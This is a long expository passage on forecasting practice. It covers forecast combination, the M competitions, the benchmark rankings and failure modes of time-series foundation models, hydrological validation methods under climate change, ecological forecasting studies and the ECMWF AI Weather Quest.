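Series with many zeros need separate treatment. In one simulated process where about 70 per cent of the values were zero, TimesFM-3 had no advantage over very simple benchmarks. The quantiles of the past values scored slightly better than its probability forecasts at every length. The simulated values were independent over time, which is the best case for a benchmark that uses only the past distribution.

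| The series | Reasonable candidates |
|---|---|
| Two or three seasonal cycles | Seasonal naive, a foundation model |
| A longer record without useful inputs | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA, their average, a foundation model |
| A known driver, measured before the outcome | Regression with that input, a foundation model that accepts inputs |
| Hundreds of related series | A global model, a foundation model, exponential smoothing for each series |
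| Mostly zeros | The past mean or distribution, Croston's method |

Three or four candidates are usually enough, since a longer list makes a lucky winner more likely.

### Choosing among near-equals

Suppose a water manager plans releases three months ahead and tests three forecasting methods over 60 months. Climatology has an MAE of 6.1 m³/s, a regression on snowpack and recent flow has 4.8, and a foundation model has 4.6. The difference between the regression and the foundation model has a standard error of 0.3, so the foundation model's lead could easily be luck. The regression is a sensible choice because it is clearly better than climatology and costs almost nothing to run. But the foundation model's true advantage over the regression could still be as large as 0.8 m³/s. If that would be worth having, the manager should run both for another year or two.

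Computing time is now a minor obstacle for a single river. In *Timestral*, Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) timed four foundation models from Mistral AI on an ordinary server processor. A forecast took 17 to 113 milliseconds with about 2,000 past values and eight threads. Staff time, data feeds and licences can matter more. For example, Google's licence limits TimesFM-3 to non-commercial use, which would rule it out for a water company.

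A method is stable if its accuracy holds up in its worst years and its forecast for a given month changes little from one origin to the next. The rolling-origin test already includes the results for the worst years. Large revisions are disruptive if people have already acted on the earlier forecast.

After adopting a method, the forecaster should save every forecast with its date and keep running the benchmark alongside it. A single bad month is no reason to switch. If 95 per cent intervals are calibrated and the months are independent, the chance that at least one monthly value in a year falls outside its interval is 46 per cent. The chance of three or more such misses is only 2 per cent, so that many should be investigated. A run of errors with the same sign is another warning. Anyone who uses a pretrained model should also record its version and repeat the test before moving to a new one.

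### Why averages of forecasts do well

Instead of picking one of several good methods, a forecaster can average their forecasts. Suppose two methods are unbiased, each has an error variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 4 = 2. The error of the average is the average of the two errors, so its variance is

(4 + 4 + 2 × 2)/4 = 3

Suppose two unbiased forecasts each have an RMSE of 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging them reduces the RMSE to 1.73, or by 13 per cent, because the errors partly cancel. With k such forecasts, the error variance of the average is 4 × (0.5 + 0.5/k). Five forecasts reduce the variance to 2.4, but it stays above 2 however many are added, because the forecasts share part of their errors. Adding a method that makes different mistakes therefore helps more than adding another version of the same one.

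Ebrahim and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts of three methods was more accurate than using any one of them on 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. They used the competition's score, which divides sMAPE and MASE by their values for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast and averages the two ratios, so lower is better. ARIMA scored 0.891, exponential smoothing 0.900, and Theta, a simple method that combines smoothing with a trend, 0.926. The plain average of their forecasts scored 0.868.

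### Equal weights or estimated ones

It seems wasteful to give a good method and a mediocre one the same weight. With a weight of w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second, the error variance is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

and it is lowest at

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 4 and 5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.61, which gives the combined forecast an error variance of 3.31. Equal weights give 3.37, less than 2 per cent more.

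In practice the forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors. With n independent past forecasts, the uncertainty in that estimate adds about 3.31/n to the variance. With 24 forecasts the total variance is 3.45, so the estimated weight does worse than equal weights. It does better only after about 60 forecasts. Combining six methods requires estimating five weights, which makes the added variance about five times as large.

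Equal weights are close to optimal when the methods are similarly accurate, and they have no estimation error. Simple averages beat estimated weights so often that econometricians call this the forecast combination puzzle. Changes over time make estimated weights even less reliable, because the method that did best in the past may not do best next year. If the methods clearly differ in accuracy and the record is long, a good compromise is to set the weights partway between equal and estimated values.

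### When combining fails

An equal-weight average of forecasts is less accurate than the best forecast if the others are bad enough. When two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is worse than the better forecast if the other's error variance is more than 1.7 times as large. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 1.1 times. If the error variances are 4 and 16 and the correlation is 0.5, the average has an error variance of 7, so the forecaster should drop the worse method.

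The methods in a combination can also fail together. One of Ebrahim and colleagues' simulated processes had a seasonal pattern that drifted over the years. Theta used a fixed pattern and did badly. At 96 months, the exponential-smoothing software also fitted an almost fixed pattern and had a MASE of 2.41, while another program fitting the same kind of model reached 1.04. Because two of its three methods failed, the combination had 2.08 times the error of ARIMA alone. Taking the median instead of the mean does not solve this problem. Across all the simulations, the median was slightly less accurate than the mean, with an average MASE of 1.71 against 1.66.

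Averaging several forecasts gives some protection against a poor one. Under absolute or squared error, the error of the averaged forecast is never larger than the mean error of the individual forecasts. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasts share, such as a failure to allow for a new dam.

Probability forecasts can be combined by averaging their quantiles or by mixing their distributions. Suppose two normal forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred on 10 and 14 m³/s. Averaging their quantiles gives a distribution centred on 12 with a standard deviation of 1. Mixing the two distributions gives a standard deviation of 2.2, because it counts the difference between their centres as uncertainty. The forecaster should check the combination's calibration, which can be poor even if every member is well calibrated.

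### What the M competitions found

Much of the evidence on simple methods and combinations comes from the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. In the first, published in 1982, experts applied 24 methods to 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics. Statistically complex methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones, and averages of several methods' forecasts did well.

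Critics objected that real forecasters have more information than the numbers in a series. The second competition, published in 1993, therefore had experts forecast 29 series in real time, with extra information from the companies that supplied the data. Simple smoothing methods and averages still did well. The third, in 2000, compared 24 methods on 3,003 series. The Theta method won, and researchers later showed that its basic form is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a small trend added.

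In M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, a more complex approach clearly won for the first time. Slawek Smyl of Uber combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained across many series, and his sMAPE was almost 10 per cent lower than that of the benchmark, an average of three smoothing methods. The runner-up used machine learning to choose weights for nine standard methods. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. But the six entries that used machine learning alone all did worse than the benchmark, and only one of them beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

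The runner-up's success is consistent with the combination puzzle. It learned its weights from many thousands of series, so they had little of the estimation error that makes weights fitted to a single series unreliable.

Machine learning dominated the M5 competition in 2020. The task was to forecast 28 days of Walmart sales for the 42,840 related series described earlier, with prices and promotional events as inputs. The winner averaged several decision-tree models with equal weights, and its error was 22 per cent lower than that of the best benchmark, exponential smoothing. However, Makridakis and colleagues report that only 7.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, even though the data suited global models.

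The M6 forecasting competition, held from 2022 to 2023, showed how little skill is possible when a series is close to unpredictable. Every four weeks for a year, teams estimated the probability that each of 100 stocks and funds would rank in each fifth by return. The benchmark assigned a probability of 20 per cent to every fifth. The best team scored only about 2 per cent better than the benchmark, and roughly three-quarters of the teams scored worse.

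Complex methods were more accurate in M4 and M5 because the large sets of series allowed them to estimate more parameters. None of the six competitions covers pretrained foundation models, so the results don't establish how good those models are.

### The leading models in 2026

Two public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval with 97 tasks and fev-bench with 100, now rank many foundation models. In September 2026, TimesFM-3 ranked first on both among the models compared in The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) and its technical report, *t0* (2026). On fev-bench, its skill score relative to the seasonal naive forecast was 48.7 per cent, compared with 47.3 for Chronos-2 and 46.7 for t0-beta.

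By 15 October, when Mistral AI released Timestral, TimesFM-3 had fallen behind both Timestral and t0-gamma, the successor to t0-beta. The table uses figures from Petralia and colleagues. GIFT-Eval errors are CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast, and fev-bench skill is based on a scaled pinball loss.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GIFT-Eval error (lower is better) | fev-bench skill (higher is better) |
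|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, largest | 209 | **0.446** | **50.4%** |
| t0-gamma | 256 | 0.452 | 49.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 331 | 0.456 | 49.0% |
| Timestral, smallest | 5 | 0.479 | 46.2% |
| Chronos-2 | 120 | 0.485 | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 35 | 0.489 | 42.6% |

In November, *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) reported an even higher fev-bench skill for the model ci-proto XL. Its developers had tuned two constants on the benchmark's validation data, so the result is slightly less independent than the score of a model developed without the benchmark.

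Such rankings usually leave out combinations and systems that adapt to each dataset. *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026) ranked all 133 complete submissions to GIFT-Eval in September. An ensemble of forecasting models came first, and an AI forecasting agent came second. Averaging seems to help foundation models too.

The top models on fev-bench are close in accuracy, with Timestral's error only about 3 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's, and the better model overall often loses on individual tasks. According to The Forecasting Company, t0-beta had a lower error than TimesFM-3 on 25 of the 100 tasks and than Chronos-2 on 43. The model in *TAFSUT* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) came eighth of 24 on fev-bench in late November but still beat Chronos-2 in point forecasts on 65 per cent of tasks. A top rank is therefore a weak guide to which model will do best on one river.

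### Is there a general gain in accuracy?

Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026) write in *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* that large-scale pretraining now defines the state of the art. Most of them work at Amazon, which develops Chronos. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* announcement says the model significantly outperforms others on major benchmarks.

The statistician Rob Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, disagrees. He argues that these models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, because one model can serve thousands of series without any fitting, but that nobody has yet shown a general gain in accuracy. He cites a 2024 review by Christoph Bergmeir, which found that many studies had compared their models with badly tuned statistical methods, or with none. He also points to contaminated benchmarks, and to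 average scores that hide large differences between types of series. He recommends a rolling-origin test on the user's own data that compares the models with well-tuned statistical methods and averages of their forecasts, and that counts all costs. Hyndman has a stake in the question because he co-developed widely used automatic procedures for ARIMA and exponential smoothing.

His complaint about weak baselines applies to some recent claims. In a test of next-day electricity prices in Texas, t0-beta had an MAE of $14.46 per megawatt-hour, 39 per cent lower than the MAE of a forecast that repeated the prices of the latest complete day. But t0-beta used 21 inputs that the baseline didn't, including weather and expected demand. A regression with the same inputs would have been a much better comparison.

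Other results contradict him. In the Nordic study, foundation models had lower errors than seasonal ARIMA and gradient boosting throughout 2025. In the TS-Arena backtest, the best foundation model clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast under a rule designed to limit leakage. The advantage over simple benchmarks also extends across different types of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divided the short-horizon tasks of GIFT-Eval into eight groups, and in every group TimesFM-3's error was between 51 and 70 per cent of the seasonal naive forecast's.

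Ebrahim and colleagues provide the most direct test, because TimesFM-3 can't have seen their simulated series and the comparison includes automatic statistical methods and the average of their forecasts. For each of the 36 combinations of process and length, they divided each method's MASE by the lowest MASE among the methods.

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | **1.01** | **1.31** |
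| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was rarely far from the best method, but it did not clearly beat ARIMA. It was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 of the 36 cases and significantly worse in nine. ARIMA's worst result came from a series with only two seasonal cycles, and excluding such short series, its worst ratio was 1.62. The other four foundation models tested had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so TimesFM-3's reliability isn't typical of foundation models.

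The advantage mostly disappears on real data. On the 1,000 M4 series, TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, about level with the plain average of three statistical methods (0.868). Four entries from 2018 scored between 0.831 and 0.849, better than any foundation model tested. When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the histories to 24 months, the best foundation model had a MASE of 1.03 and the statistical average had 1.10. This result fits the simulations, but the team did not test whether the difference was significant.

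They also forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. ARIMA had a MASE of 0.540, the statistical average 0.556 and TimesFM-3 0.607. These differences were not significant, and a single 18-month period can't show much about other periods.

Hyndman is right that foundation models have not been shown to be generally more accurate than well-implemented statistical methods, at least for single monthly series with a long history. His argument about computing costs is weaker now that a model with 5 million parameters can run on one processor core and achieve a skill score of 46 per cent on fev-bench. Foundation models are worth considering, especially for short records or for thousands of series that nobody has time to model one by one.

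### Failures on simple patterns

A model with a high average score can still forecast an easy series badly. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on 28 artificial processes, including straight lines, waves and exponential growth. All three models flattened exponential growth and tended to pull trends and waves back towards the past average.

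They also did badly with leading indicators, which are inputs that move before the outcome does. In one test, the input was an exact copy of a random walk, shifted so that it revealed the future values. Chronos-2's error relative to the naive forecast should have dropped to almost nothing, but it fell only from 1.02 to 0.98.

A test on the Delaware River gave a milder result. Water takes about 14 hours to travel between two gauges 100 miles apart, so readings upstream help predict the flow downstream. Ghoroghchian and colleagues forecast the downstream flow 14 hours ahead with Chronos-2 and with DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters that they trained on data from the river.

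| MASE | Without the upstream gauge | With the upstream gauge |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 8.82 | **6.69** |
| Chronos-2 | **7.16** | 6.74 |

Data from the upstream gauge improved the small model far more, but the two models ended up almost equally accurate, with the linear model ahead by a negligible margin of less than 1 per cent. The linear model is still a good choice for this river because it needs little computation and is easy to inspect.

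Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that Chronos-2's design limits it, because fine-tuning it on all 28 processes at once helped only slightly. That conclusion is premature. Fine-tuning on leading indicators alone reduced its relative error by 24 per cent, and they accept that longer training might help with the full set. Si Salem and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own model. Inputs with known future values, such as planned promotions, lowered its error by 11 per cent, but inputs known only up to the forecast origin lowered it by 1 per cent. Either the benchmark tasks contain few useful leading indicators, or current models can't use them well.

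The study did not cover TimesFM-3 or Timestral, but Ebrahim and colleagues found a simple failure in TimesFM-3 too. They gave the model 200 values of a process that had grown and then levelled off near 200. Its average forecast fell to 128 by the 48th step, although the process stayed flat. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive forecast.

Researchers don't yet know why this happens. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) found that three of nine foundation models responded to trends in the wrong direction, even though their internal states correctly identified 87 to 96 per cent of the trends. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 overestimate how long patterns persist, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards the past average. The direction of the error may depend on the pattern and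 the model.

A forecaster can check for these failures in a few minutes by testing a candidate model on artificial series that resemble the real problem. For a river, these might be a steady decline, a level that has settled after a new dam, and a downstream flow that copies an upstream gauge 14 hours later. If the model gets one badly wrong, the forecaster should closely examine the periods in the rolling-origin test when the real river behaved that way.

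## Testing environmental forecasts when conditions change

A test on the last few years of a record measures a method's accuracy under the conditions of those years. Many environmental forecasts are for other conditions, such as a drier climate or a lake invaded by a new species. A method that does well in the test can fail when future conditions are outside the range the test covered.

Suppose evaporation takes 500 mm of rain a year from a catchment, and the rest reaches the river. In recent years rainfall varied between 900 and 1,100 mm, so about half of it became flow. A model that predicts flow as half of rainfall is wrong by at most 50 mm in those years. If rainfall later drops to 700 mm, the model predicts 350 mm of flow, but the actual flow is only 200 mm. The error is 150 mm, or 75 per cent of the actual flow.

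This shows up in the individual errors for the recent years but not in their average, because the model's forecasts were too high in the drier years and too low in the wetter ones.

### Klemeš's four tests

Hydrologists call fitting a model "calibration" and usually call checking it on other data "validation", even when that check is the final test. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed making the check harder when the model's task is harder, and matching it as closely as possible to how the model will be used. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *RAT*, list the four levels of this scheme. The table shows how each level would apply to a river in a drying climate.

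| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Suitable for forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | Another period on the same river | The same river in a similar climate |
| Proxy-basin | One river | A neighbouring river | A river without a gauge |
| Differential split-sample | Wet years | Dry years on the same river | The same river in a drier climate |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years on one river | Dry years on a neighbouring river | A river without a gauge in a drier climate |

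If the climate is expected to become wetter, the hydrologist calibrates on dry years and tests on wet ones.

Klemeš regarded passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient. Nicolle and colleagues point out that the difference between past wet and dry years may be much smaller than the coming change. They also cite Fowler and colleagues (2018), who found that the result depends on how the hydrologist calibrates the model, so when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether its structure is at fault.

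Evidence is mixed on how much the differential test adds. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* applied Klemeš's scheme to three models on three catchments in Zimbabwe. According to Nicolle and colleagues, the differential test gave much the same results there as the ordinary one, but a later study of four other models found it better at distinguishing between them.

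Both kinds of test require calibrating the model more than once, which is impractical for models that experts tune by hand. Nicolle and colleagues therefore propose a check that uses the pattern of errors in a single run of at least 20 years:

1. Calculate the model's bias in each year, as a percentage of the measured flow.
2. Correlate the yearly biases with the year's temperature, rainfall, or ratio of rainfall to potential evaporation.
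3. Treat a significant correlation as a warning that the model may fail in a different climate.

In the opening example, the bias is +12.5 per cent in a year with 900 mm of rain and −8.3 per cent in a year with 1,100 mm, so the check would detect the problem even without a very dry year. On 21 French catchments, the check gave nearly the same relation between bias and climate as an exhaustive test that calibrated the model on every possible ten-year period.

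Santos, Andréassian and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of robustness of hydrological models*, ran this check on 352 catchments in Denmark, France and Sweden. The yearly bias of a simple model called GR6J was significantly correlated with temperature in 28 per cent of the catchments and with rainfall in 16 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Some of these correlations may come from the data rather than the model. For example, the weather stations used for the French data changed over the years, which could create a false trend.

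When the record is short, passing the check is weak evidence that the problem is absent. With 20 years of data and a true correlation of 0.3, the check would miss the problem about three times in four.

### The dispute over split samples

Some hydrologists object to the ordinary split-sample test because it keeps useful data out of calibration. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, measured the effect of withholding data on three North American rivers, using two models with 6 and 21 parameters. They had 25 years of data for each river. They used the first year to warm up the models, drew eight years at random for testing and kept the other 16 for calibration. They calibrated each model on random selections of 1 to 15 of those 16 years, and on all 16. They repeated this with 30 sets of test years, running almost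 240,000 calibrations in total.

Arsenault and colleagues found that the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) on the test years rose as they calibrated on more years. Using all 16 years was significantly better than the typical result with 15, but the gain was small, and they acknowledge that a difference of 0.001 in NSE may have no practical use. On five more rivers, the sixteenth year brought a significant gain for seven of the ten combinations of river and model. On a river with a longer record, they calibrated on up to 35 years, and the last few added almost nothing.

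This pattern matches the earlier formula, in which a model's variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data. Going from 8 years of data to 16 halves the variance, but going from 15 to 16 reduces it by only 6 per cent. A hydrologist who permanently sets aside half of a short record therefore loses much more than one who sets aside a single year.

Arsenault and colleagues also argue that validation leads people to reject good models. Even a well-calibrated model has about an even chance of scoring worse on a single validation year than on the calibration years, because some years are harder to simulate than others. To see whether they could at least use validation to pick out the better calibrations, they kept only those that scored as well in validation as in calibration, but calibrating on all 16 years still did better.

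Their study can't show what happens when the climate changes, because they chose rivers without a trend in flow and drew the test years at random, so the test years resembled the calibration years. Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split‐Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, used a more realistic design, testing models on years after the period used to build them. They compared 50 ways of splitting the data for two models on 463 catchments in the United States.

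Calibrating on the full record and skipping validation was the most robust choice. Calibrating on older data and validating on newer data gave worse results in every analysis. One likely reason is that the final model isn't calibrated on the most recent years, which tend to be most like the years that follow. Both models were fairly simple, and according to a comment on the study in Eos, a science magazine, the conclusion needs further testing with other types of model. Training a neural network, for example, may require validation data to determine when to stop.

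The dispute mostly disappears once hydrologists separate building the best model, which takes all the data, from estimating its accuracy, which takes data the model has not used. Arsenault and colleagues go too far when they call validation "futile at best, detrimental at worst" and propose judging a model only by its NSE on the full calibration record, because that score only measures how well the model fits data it has already used. Their own evidence against validation comes from eight years of data that they held back.

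The usual practice of refitting on all the data after the test serves both aims. Arsenault and colleagues suggest it as a compromise for hydrologists who want to keep the validation step, and Shen (2023), in *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, recommends it for any model going into operation.

The order of testing and calibration matters even more when the climate is changing. The hydrologist has to run the differential test before calibrating on all the years, because afterwards no dry years remain to show whether the model works in conditions outside its calibration data. The test may slightly understate the recalibrated model's accuracy, because recalibration includes some dry years.

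### Simple and complex models in ecology

In *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices*, Harris, Taylor and White (2018) tested forecasts of how many bird species observers record along 40-kilometre survey routes in the United States. They trained six methods on data from 1982 to 2003 and forecast the number of species for each year from 2004 to 2013 at 1,237 sites.

The long-term average, the naive forecast and an automatically selected ARIMA model used only a site's past counts. The other three methods used elevation, weather and satellite measurements of vegetation. One predicted the number of species directly, one predicted each species separately and added up the probabilities, and one predicted all the species together.

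None of the other five methods consistently beat the site's average, and all of them had a larger mean absolute error. The ARIMA software selected a constant forecast 67 per cent of the time. The environmental models did worst, even though Harris and colleagues gave them weather data measured in the forecast years, which a real forecaster would not have had.

Their R² values, between 0.52 and 0.78, mainly reflect differences between sites. A site with 60 species this year will usually have more next year than a site with 30, and a model can predict that difference without predicting how either site will change. The methods based on a site's own counts had R² values between 0.67 and 0.87. Ecologists often use relations between places to forecast changes over time, but this result shows that accuracy across places is not enough to justify doing so.

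The model that treated each species separately also produced intervals that were much too narrow. Only 72 per cent of outcomes fell within its 95 per cent intervals, because it treated its errors for different species as independent. Suppose 100 species each have a 50 per cent chance of being present. The standard deviation of the number present is 5 if the species are independent, but about 12 if every pair has a correlation of 0.05.

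Forecasters can also mistake a change in measurement for a real environmental change. Differences between observers accounted for 21 per cent of the variance in the training data, so a site could seem to gain or lose species when a new person took over the survey. Correcting for observer differences improved most of the forecasts.

The bird data were a poor test of forecasting under change, because the number of species hardly changed. After the correction for observers, the number varied around each site's average with a standard deviation of about 3.6 species, and a site's departure from its average in one year explained only 1.3 per cent of the variance in the next year's. The average is close to the best possible forecast for such a series. Environmental models could do better than the average where the number of species rises or falls steadily, or over several decades. Harris and colleagues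 have archived forecasts up to 2050 so that others can check them.

Other studies also support simple models for populations that change little. *Complexity is costly*, a meta-analysis of short-term population forecasts by Ward, Holmes and colleagues, found that more complex models generally performed worse. Harris and colleagues cite research on fish stocks in which simple models predicted fairly stable series best and complex models helped only with more dynamic ones.

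In *Beyond single-species models*, Clark, Ernest and colleagues (2025) studied a dynamic system in an Arizona desert, using 25 years of monthly trapping records for nine rodent species that compete for resources. Unlike the bird counts, each species' captures were correlated with its own captures up to 20 months earlier. In the full model, each species' numbers could depend on temperature, vegetation and the previous month's numbers of all nine species. This model forecast up to a year ahead more accurately than simpler models that treated each species alone.

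The full model needed 81 coefficients for the links between months alone, so Clark and colleagues restricted the coefficients to keep the forecasts stable. They also had about 300 months of data, far more than most ecologists have. The result comes from one site, but it shows that complexity can help when it represents real interactions and there are enough data to estimate them.

### Mechanistic and statistical models under new conditions

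A mechanistic model represents the processes that produce the outcome, such as rain, evaporation and flow. A statistical model relies on patterns in past data. The main argument for mechanistic models is that a process may keep working the same way after the old patterns stop holding, as they apparently did for the fish eggs at Scripps Pier.

In the opening example, a model that subtracts 500 mm for evaporation correctly predicts 200 mm of flow when only 700 mm of rain falls. A straight-line regression fitted to the wetter years could have given the same relation, but only knowledge of the process gives a reason to trust it at 700 mm. Even the process-based model fails at 400 mm of rain, where it would predict a flow of −100 mm because it doesn't account for dry soil losing less water.

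Ecologists disagree about how far mechanistic models can predict. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) review both sides in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*. They cite as one success a forecast of the peak of an influenza outbreak up to seven weeks ahead. But some researchers argue that ecosystems are too complex to predict in detail and can enter states no one has seen before.

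Even a model with the right equations can fail quickly if the system is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If the error starts at δ and grows at a rate λ, it reaches δe^(λt) after time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error exceeds some limit Δ, which happens at

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose λ is 0.1 per day and the forecast is useful until its error reaches 50 per cent. With an initial error of 1 per cent, the forecast is useful for 39 days. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends this to only 62 days. Petchey and colleagues simulated a chaotic population and forecast it with the same equations but slightly wrong starting values or growth rates. The correlation between the forecasts and the true population sizes fell to nearly zero within 30 generations.

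Charles Perretti and colleagues reported that nonparametric methods could forecast noisy, nonlinear systems better than parametric models. A parametric model, such as most mechanistic models, has fixed equations with a few parameters to estimate. A nonparametric method might instead find past moments that resemble the present and average what happened after them. Florian Hartig and Carsten Dormann challenged this finding.

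*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* gives two reasons why a parametric model might forecast less accurately than a nonparametric one. Estimating the parameters of a chaotic system is unstable and can give biased values, and the model's equations may differ from the real system, a problem that Perretti's team calls "the true model myth". A better fitting procedure could solve the first problem but not the second. In either case, a nonparametric method's accuracy under familiar conditions is weak evidence of its accuracy under new ones, because a method that relies on similar past moments may have none to use.

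Adding more processes to a river model doesn't guarantee that it will work in a different climate either. In Sweden, Santos and colleagues compared GR6J, which has six parameters plus two for snow, with S-HYPE, a much more detailed model with about 100. The two models' yearly biases were correlated with climate in similar numbers of catchments, though often not the same ones. A mechanistic model therefore needs the same differential test as a statistical one. Running both kinds can also help, because a large disagreement between them in dry years is a sign that at least one is unreliable in such years.

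### The AI Weather Quest

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the largest recent real-time test of this kind. Since August 2025, its AI Weather Quest has collected global forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall three and four weeks ahead. At that range, the current state of the atmosphere gives only limited information about the outcome. ECMWF (2026) reports that more than 45 teams from over 20 countries took part in the first year.

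Each forecast gives the probabilities of five categories, from the lowest fifth of past values to the highest. The organisers set the boundaries using 20 years of data, taking five dates around the target date in each year to enlarge the sample to 100 values. They compare the forecasts with climatology using the ranked probability skill score, so a team that gives every category a 20 per cent chance scores zero.

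Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Weather Quest*, analysed the first two 13-week periods. From September to November 2025, five models beat climatology at both three and four weeks ahead, averaged over the three variables, and from December to February seven did. These counts include only the best model from each of the top ten teams. Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, report that 35 teams took part in the first period and 37 in the second, though many did not submit a complete set of forecasts.

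Talib and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the teams were improving their models. That is plausible, and ECMWF says that more teams and models beat climatology as the year went on. However, winter may have been easier to predict than autumn, and a single year of forecasts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

MicroDuet, from a team that included Microsoft and several universities, ranked first at both lead times in both periods. It uses machine learning to correct errors in ECMWF's physical forecasts, and its skill was significantly higher than the physical model's alone for all three variables. The best system that did not use a physical forecast as input brought significant improvements mainly for rainfall.

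Correcting a physical model works well because part of its error is systematic. If its temperature forecasts are on average 2 °C too high and have an RMSE of 3 °C, removing the bias alone reduces the RMSE to √(9 − 4), or about 2.2 °C. The physical model is still needed for the difficult part, predicting how the atmosphere will develop. A correction learned from past forecasts stays accurate only while the model keeps making the same errors, so the correction needs updating as the model or the climate changes.

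Climate change also affects the benchmark. Suppose a region's temperatures are now 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than in the 20-year reference period. Someone who knows only this could give the warmest category a 29 per cent chance and the coldest 13 per cent every week, and get an average skill score of about 0.05 without predicting any weather. Evaluating forecasts for a warming region therefore requires a second benchmark that includes the trend.

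The Quest's global average can hide large differences between regions. ECMWF plans to add regional scores in the second year, which will be more useful to someone forecasting for a single country.

### Choosing a test that resembles the intended use

The forecaster should first compare conditions in the record with those expected over the forecast period. Suppose a river's 20-year record shows average annual rainfall of 1,000 mm, with a standard deviation of 150 mm. Climate projections suggest a future average of 850 mm with the same variability. If rainfall is roughly normally distributed, the five driest years on record will average about 820 mm. The forecaster can calibrate on the other 15 years and test on these five, which resemble a typical future year.

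But the driest year on record will typically have had about 720 mm, and about one future year in five would be drier. No split of the record can test the model on those years. The forecaster should report this limit alongside the accuracy figure, and can at least check whether the model's bias grows as the years get drier.

If a model will be used to plan for long droughts, a run of dry years is a better test than the same number of scattered ones, which can't show how well the model performs in a long drought. Santos and colleagues explain that in slow-reacting catchments, one year's rainfall can affect the flow for several years, possibly through groundwater. In both kinds of test, the model should run through the whole record so that its soil moisture and groundwater stay realistic, but only the chosen years should count towards the score.

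When the record contains nothing similar to the expected future, data from other places may partly substitute for it. For example, a forecaster could test the model on a river that already has the expected climate, although soils and vegetation there may differ too. The bird study is a reason to use such a test alongside a test over time, not instead of one.

Test forecasts should extend as far ahead as the real forecast, and they should use projected rather than measured rainfall if the real forecast will. A ten-year test gives only limited support to a forecast for 2070, because the methods may rank differently in accuracy as the climate moves further from its past state.

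For forecasts a few weeks ahead, a real-time test like the Quest is practical and avoids most of these problems, but a water manager planning for the next 30 years can't wait for one. The manager could instead run the differential test now, recalibrate the model on the full record, and choose a plan that would still work if flows in the driest years fell below the forecast by as much as they did in that test.
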